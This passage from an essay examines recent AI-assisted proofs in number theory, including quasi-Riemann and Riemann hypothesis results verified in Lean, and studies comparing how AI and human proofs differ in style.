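where ν is the fluid's viscosity. This makes the Navier–Stokes equations true by definition, so the work lies in showing that the force has the required properties, such as eventually no longer changing with time. The program runs on a known encoding and a 1973 method for making computations reversible.

Xie gives no totals for the grades, because many families have mixed ones. The labels sort roughly into 16 families under some form of "new", 9 under "combination", 12 under a mixture of the two and 1 under "incremental". Xie also describes a recurring pattern of using established methods in new settings.

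The survey found no new conjecture and no new foundational theory comparable to motives or perfectoid spaces, two frameworks that changed how mathematicians think about large parts of geometry and number theory. This is evidence that famous problems can be solved without a new theory, but a reading that picks out three devices could miss a theory that a 200-page proof develops gradually.

The individual grades are less reliable than this overall picture. Some families in the second group of 21 had no fresh literature search, and Xie points out that even the full searches could miss a Russian paper from the 1980s or an unpublished talk. In Gupta and Pruthi's experiment, models that had to search for the source of a disguised paper missed it about a third to a half of the time. If the searches here failed as often, many old devices would look new.

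Some of the papers don't cite all their sources. The reasoning summary for a proof about charged particles moving near the speed of light cites work by Christophe Cheverry and Slim Ibrahim six times, but the paper doesn't mention it. At least four of the results are close to earlier ones by other people or AI systems.

The sample is also unusual because Xie chose its 38 families, out of 372, for their famous problems, which tend to be ones that familiar methods have failed to solve. The rest of the release includes many improvements to existing bounds and may contain a larger share of incremental work.

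One of the devices may already have contributed to further research. In a separate manuscript, Xie used a lemma from a proof about three-layer circuits to derive a limit on circuits with any fixed number of layers.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

Euler's proof that there are infinitely many primes used the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. If we raise every denominator to a power s, we get the zeta function,

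ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ….

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended this function to complex values of s and found that the places where it equals zero control how evenly the primes are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from some known exceptions, every zero has a real part of 1/2.

A quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that no zero has a real part above some fixed limit below 1. OpenAI's limit is 7/8. If the real parts are at most θ, the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x grows roughly like x^θ. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Ignoring smaller factors, the error would be around 10²¹ with a limit of 7/8 and around 10¹² with a limit of 1/2.

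The 199-page proof studies the Möbius function, which is 0 for numbers divisible by the square of a prime. For other numbers it is 1 or −1, depending on whether they have an even or odd number of prime factors. The more these values cancel when we add them up, the smaller the region where zeros can be. In outline, the proof bounds the sum as follows:

1. It places the sum in a large family of similar sums, each multiplied by a different pattern based on sixth powers. Some members of the family are nearly copies of the original, so a bound on the family's average also limits the original.
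2. A standard technique from Fourier analysis turns the family into expressions called cubic Gauss sums.
3. These are the coefficients of a function from work by Tomio Kubota and Samuel Patterson in the 1970s. A symmetry of this function replaces the sixth-power patterns with quadratic ones.
4. Known estimates for quadratic patterns are strong enough to finish the argument.

Xie found no earlier use of this symmetry to bound sums of the Möbius function, and so calls the design a combination that is "leaning new". The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating similarly told the Hindustan Times that the proof uses "a lot of things that people had toyed with" but may have lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Jacob Tsimerman gave a similar account of the unit distance problem, saying he had considered the crucial step but found it too daunting to pursue.

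Keating called the result a "colossal shock", so it wasn't predictable even though its ingredients were familiar. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says in Roberts that a human would have received an "instant Fields Medal" for one of the October proofs. These reactions support Existence at the level of techniques, provided the proof is correct. Xie lists OpenAI's Lean version as unreviewed and warns that the third step needs especially careful checking.

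### How people shortened the Siegel-zero proof

The October release also included a separate proof about L-functions, which generalize the zeta function and describe how primes interact with other numbers. A Landau–Siegel zero would be a zero of an L-function at a real number very close to 1. Numerical checks made such zeros seem unlikely, but nobody had ruled them out. A generalized version of the quasi-Riemann result implies that none exist, but mathematicians wanted a direct proof because the problem had been important for so long.

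Within a month, people had made that proof much simpler. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Ben Green of Oxford developed a new version in conversations with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and said that "no human originality is claimed". In a 19 October post sketching the proof, Terence Tao called Green's version "particularly elegant". Several people then used Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to refine it. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened the proof to three pages.

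Barreto said he had aimed for more elementary classical tools and that the shorter length was a side effect. If his proof is correct, the theorem follows from classical methods, and anyone who guessed from the first proof, in OpenAI's original paper, that the problem needed new concepts was wrong.

The episode also shows how people can understand a machine's proof. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another of the new versions, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI to explain the main new ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck. But these mathematicians had an easier job than judging an untested idea, because they knew the theorem and had a proof to work from.

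### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. He released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Claude had also written a description in ordinary language, but it was more than 250,000 pages long and Alpöge decided not to publish it.

The next day, two independent groups, one of them the non-profit that develops Lean, said they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Understanding AI reports that the groups used more than one checker. The proof could be wrong only if all of those checkers shared an unnoticed bug.

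People could therefore accept the proof without understanding any of it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify it, told the Hindustan Times that "we just don't know what the proof is". The result is superhuman in the strongest sense, but it isn't evidence that people can judge a whole because they know its parts, since they used an exact checker because they couldn't read the argument.

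The AI's share of the achievement is harder to determine. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* presents it as joint work to which Alpöge contributed taste and expertise. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that his contribution was larger earlier. Anthropic says that in a previous attempt Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a partial result that extended other mathematicians' ideas.

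Many mathematicians had expected the problem to require something new. Tao told Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that people prize such problems because they are fairly sure a proof needs either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. Only the first would be a new concept in the sense used here, since a new connection between existing areas can be a recombination. The proof could therefore meet Tao's expectation whether or not recombination was enough. His expectation would be wrong only if the proof needed neither, and existing tools reached further than people had thought.

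Nobody could yet say which of these had happened. Keating's first impression was that the proof uses "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. That would make it a different combination, but the ingredients could still be familiar to mathematicians. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much of the proof was a deep conceptual breakthrough and how much came from existing techniques. He added that it seems to use "an awful lot of mathematics".

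The proof's length doesn't settle the question either. Reading all 17 million lines of Lean at 100 lines an hour would take 85 years of full-time work. But *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines, which would take about 19 weeks to read at the same speed. If the report is right, more than 99% of the original was unnecessary, and mathematicians may be able to identify the main ideas fairly soon.

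Alessandro Masullo's rival draft might offer a useful comparison, because he wrote it without AI. Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced it hours after Alpöge's release. The draft is 900 pages long according to Understanding AI, and 940 according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Masullo says the manuscript is far from ready, and Datta says its logic has gaps. If Masullo can fill them, the result was within reach of a human working alone, and mathematicians could compare the concepts in the two proofs.

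Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37". The comparison fits the proof's surprise better than its content, because Go players could see at once that Move 37 was a shoulder hit in an unusual place, while mathematicians can't yet describe what Claude and Alpöge did.

### How AI proofs differ from human ones

Two research projects measured how AI and human proofs differ instead of relying on specialists' impressions. Aryal compared OpenAI's Lean proofs with mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that hundreds of people have written and reviewed. OpenAI's proofs were harder to predict for a simple language model trained on mathlib's source code, at 7.00 bits per token compared with 5.15 for mathlib text left out of the training. However, 76% of this gap came from the names of lemmas, definitions and hypotheses.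 Lean code that people had written for individual research projects measured 6.67 bits per token, so much of the difference is between polished library code and other Lean code.

Aryal then measured the complete derivations that Lean builds from the text. Unnecessary intermediate claims make the derivation larger in 40% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13% of proofs in mathlib.

OpenAI's proofs also contain more repetition than mathlib's. Aryal calculated how much shorter a proof could be if it established each repeated piece once and reused it. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of this possible saving and OpenAI's achieve 31%. For proofs that don't call any automated tools, the figures are 86% and 55%. If a 1,000-step proof could shrink to 500 steps, it would have about 635 steps at mathlib's overall rate and about 845 at OpenAI's.

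This repetition could be a sign that the systems combine existing tools without building many new ones, because naming a repeated argument is often the first step towards a new concept. But if a model finds a proof in ordinary language and then translates it into Lean, the repetition may come only from the translation. Mathlib's reviewers also insist on tidy proofs, while researchers hurrying to finish a result may not tidy theirs.

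In the second project, *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in order. For each proposition, they gave the model the statement and the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it could cite, but not Euclid's proof. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 three times and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

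The similarity of two proofs of the same proposition can be measured by dividing the number of items that both cite by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and the other cites B, C, D and E, their similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. The average similarity was about 0.68 between runs of Opus, but only 0.37 between those runs and Euclid's proofs in Thomas Heath's English translation. The other two models showed the same general pattern.

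The models tended to build arguments from definitions and axioms, which made up about 40% of their citations, compared with 13% in the human proofs. Opus made almost twice as many citations as Euclid, and the other two models made about 2.6 times as many.

Most of this difference is in the level of detail. An AI judge, with some checking by human experts, found that about 68% of Opus's proofs followed Euclid's reasoning but cited it at a different level of detail. The models had to list everything they used, whereas Euclid often left obvious steps unstated. Another 5% of the proofs had identical citations, and 27% took a different route. Different routes were more common for propositions with long human proofs, where they made up as much as 69% of Opus's proofs.

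Li and colleagues compared the models with a single human text, so their results don't show how much two mathematicians would differ if they proved the same propositions independently. The study also covers only theorems whose proofs have been known for over 2,000 years. Still, a habit of working from small, basic steps would help explain why people find AI proofs tiring to read. Each step is easier to check, but there are more of them, and the overall plan is harder to see.

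### How close the systems stayed to human data

The recombination hope is about an AI that stays close to human data, and outsiders can't tell whether these systems did, because their developers have disclosed little about how they trained them. Reinforcement learning with a proof checker might have moved a model far from human mathematics, as self-play moved AlphaGo Zero far from human Go. It might also have left the model close to its original distribution and only made good combinations more common.

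We can't distinguish between these possibilities from the proofs alone. A system trained without human proofs could rediscover familiar techniques, as AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences. A system trained on human proofs can write in an unfamiliar style. The models that Li and colleagues tested had almost certainly seen Euclid's proofs in training, but they often cited different things than Euclid did.

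OpenAI and Anthropic could investigate this directly by calculating the probability of each step of a successful proof, including the reasoning that led to it, under the model before reinforcement learning. If every step was reasonably likely, the proof would be a much better example of what a model close to human data can find. If some crucial steps were extremely unlikely, the proof would be better evidence of what training with an exact checker can achieve.
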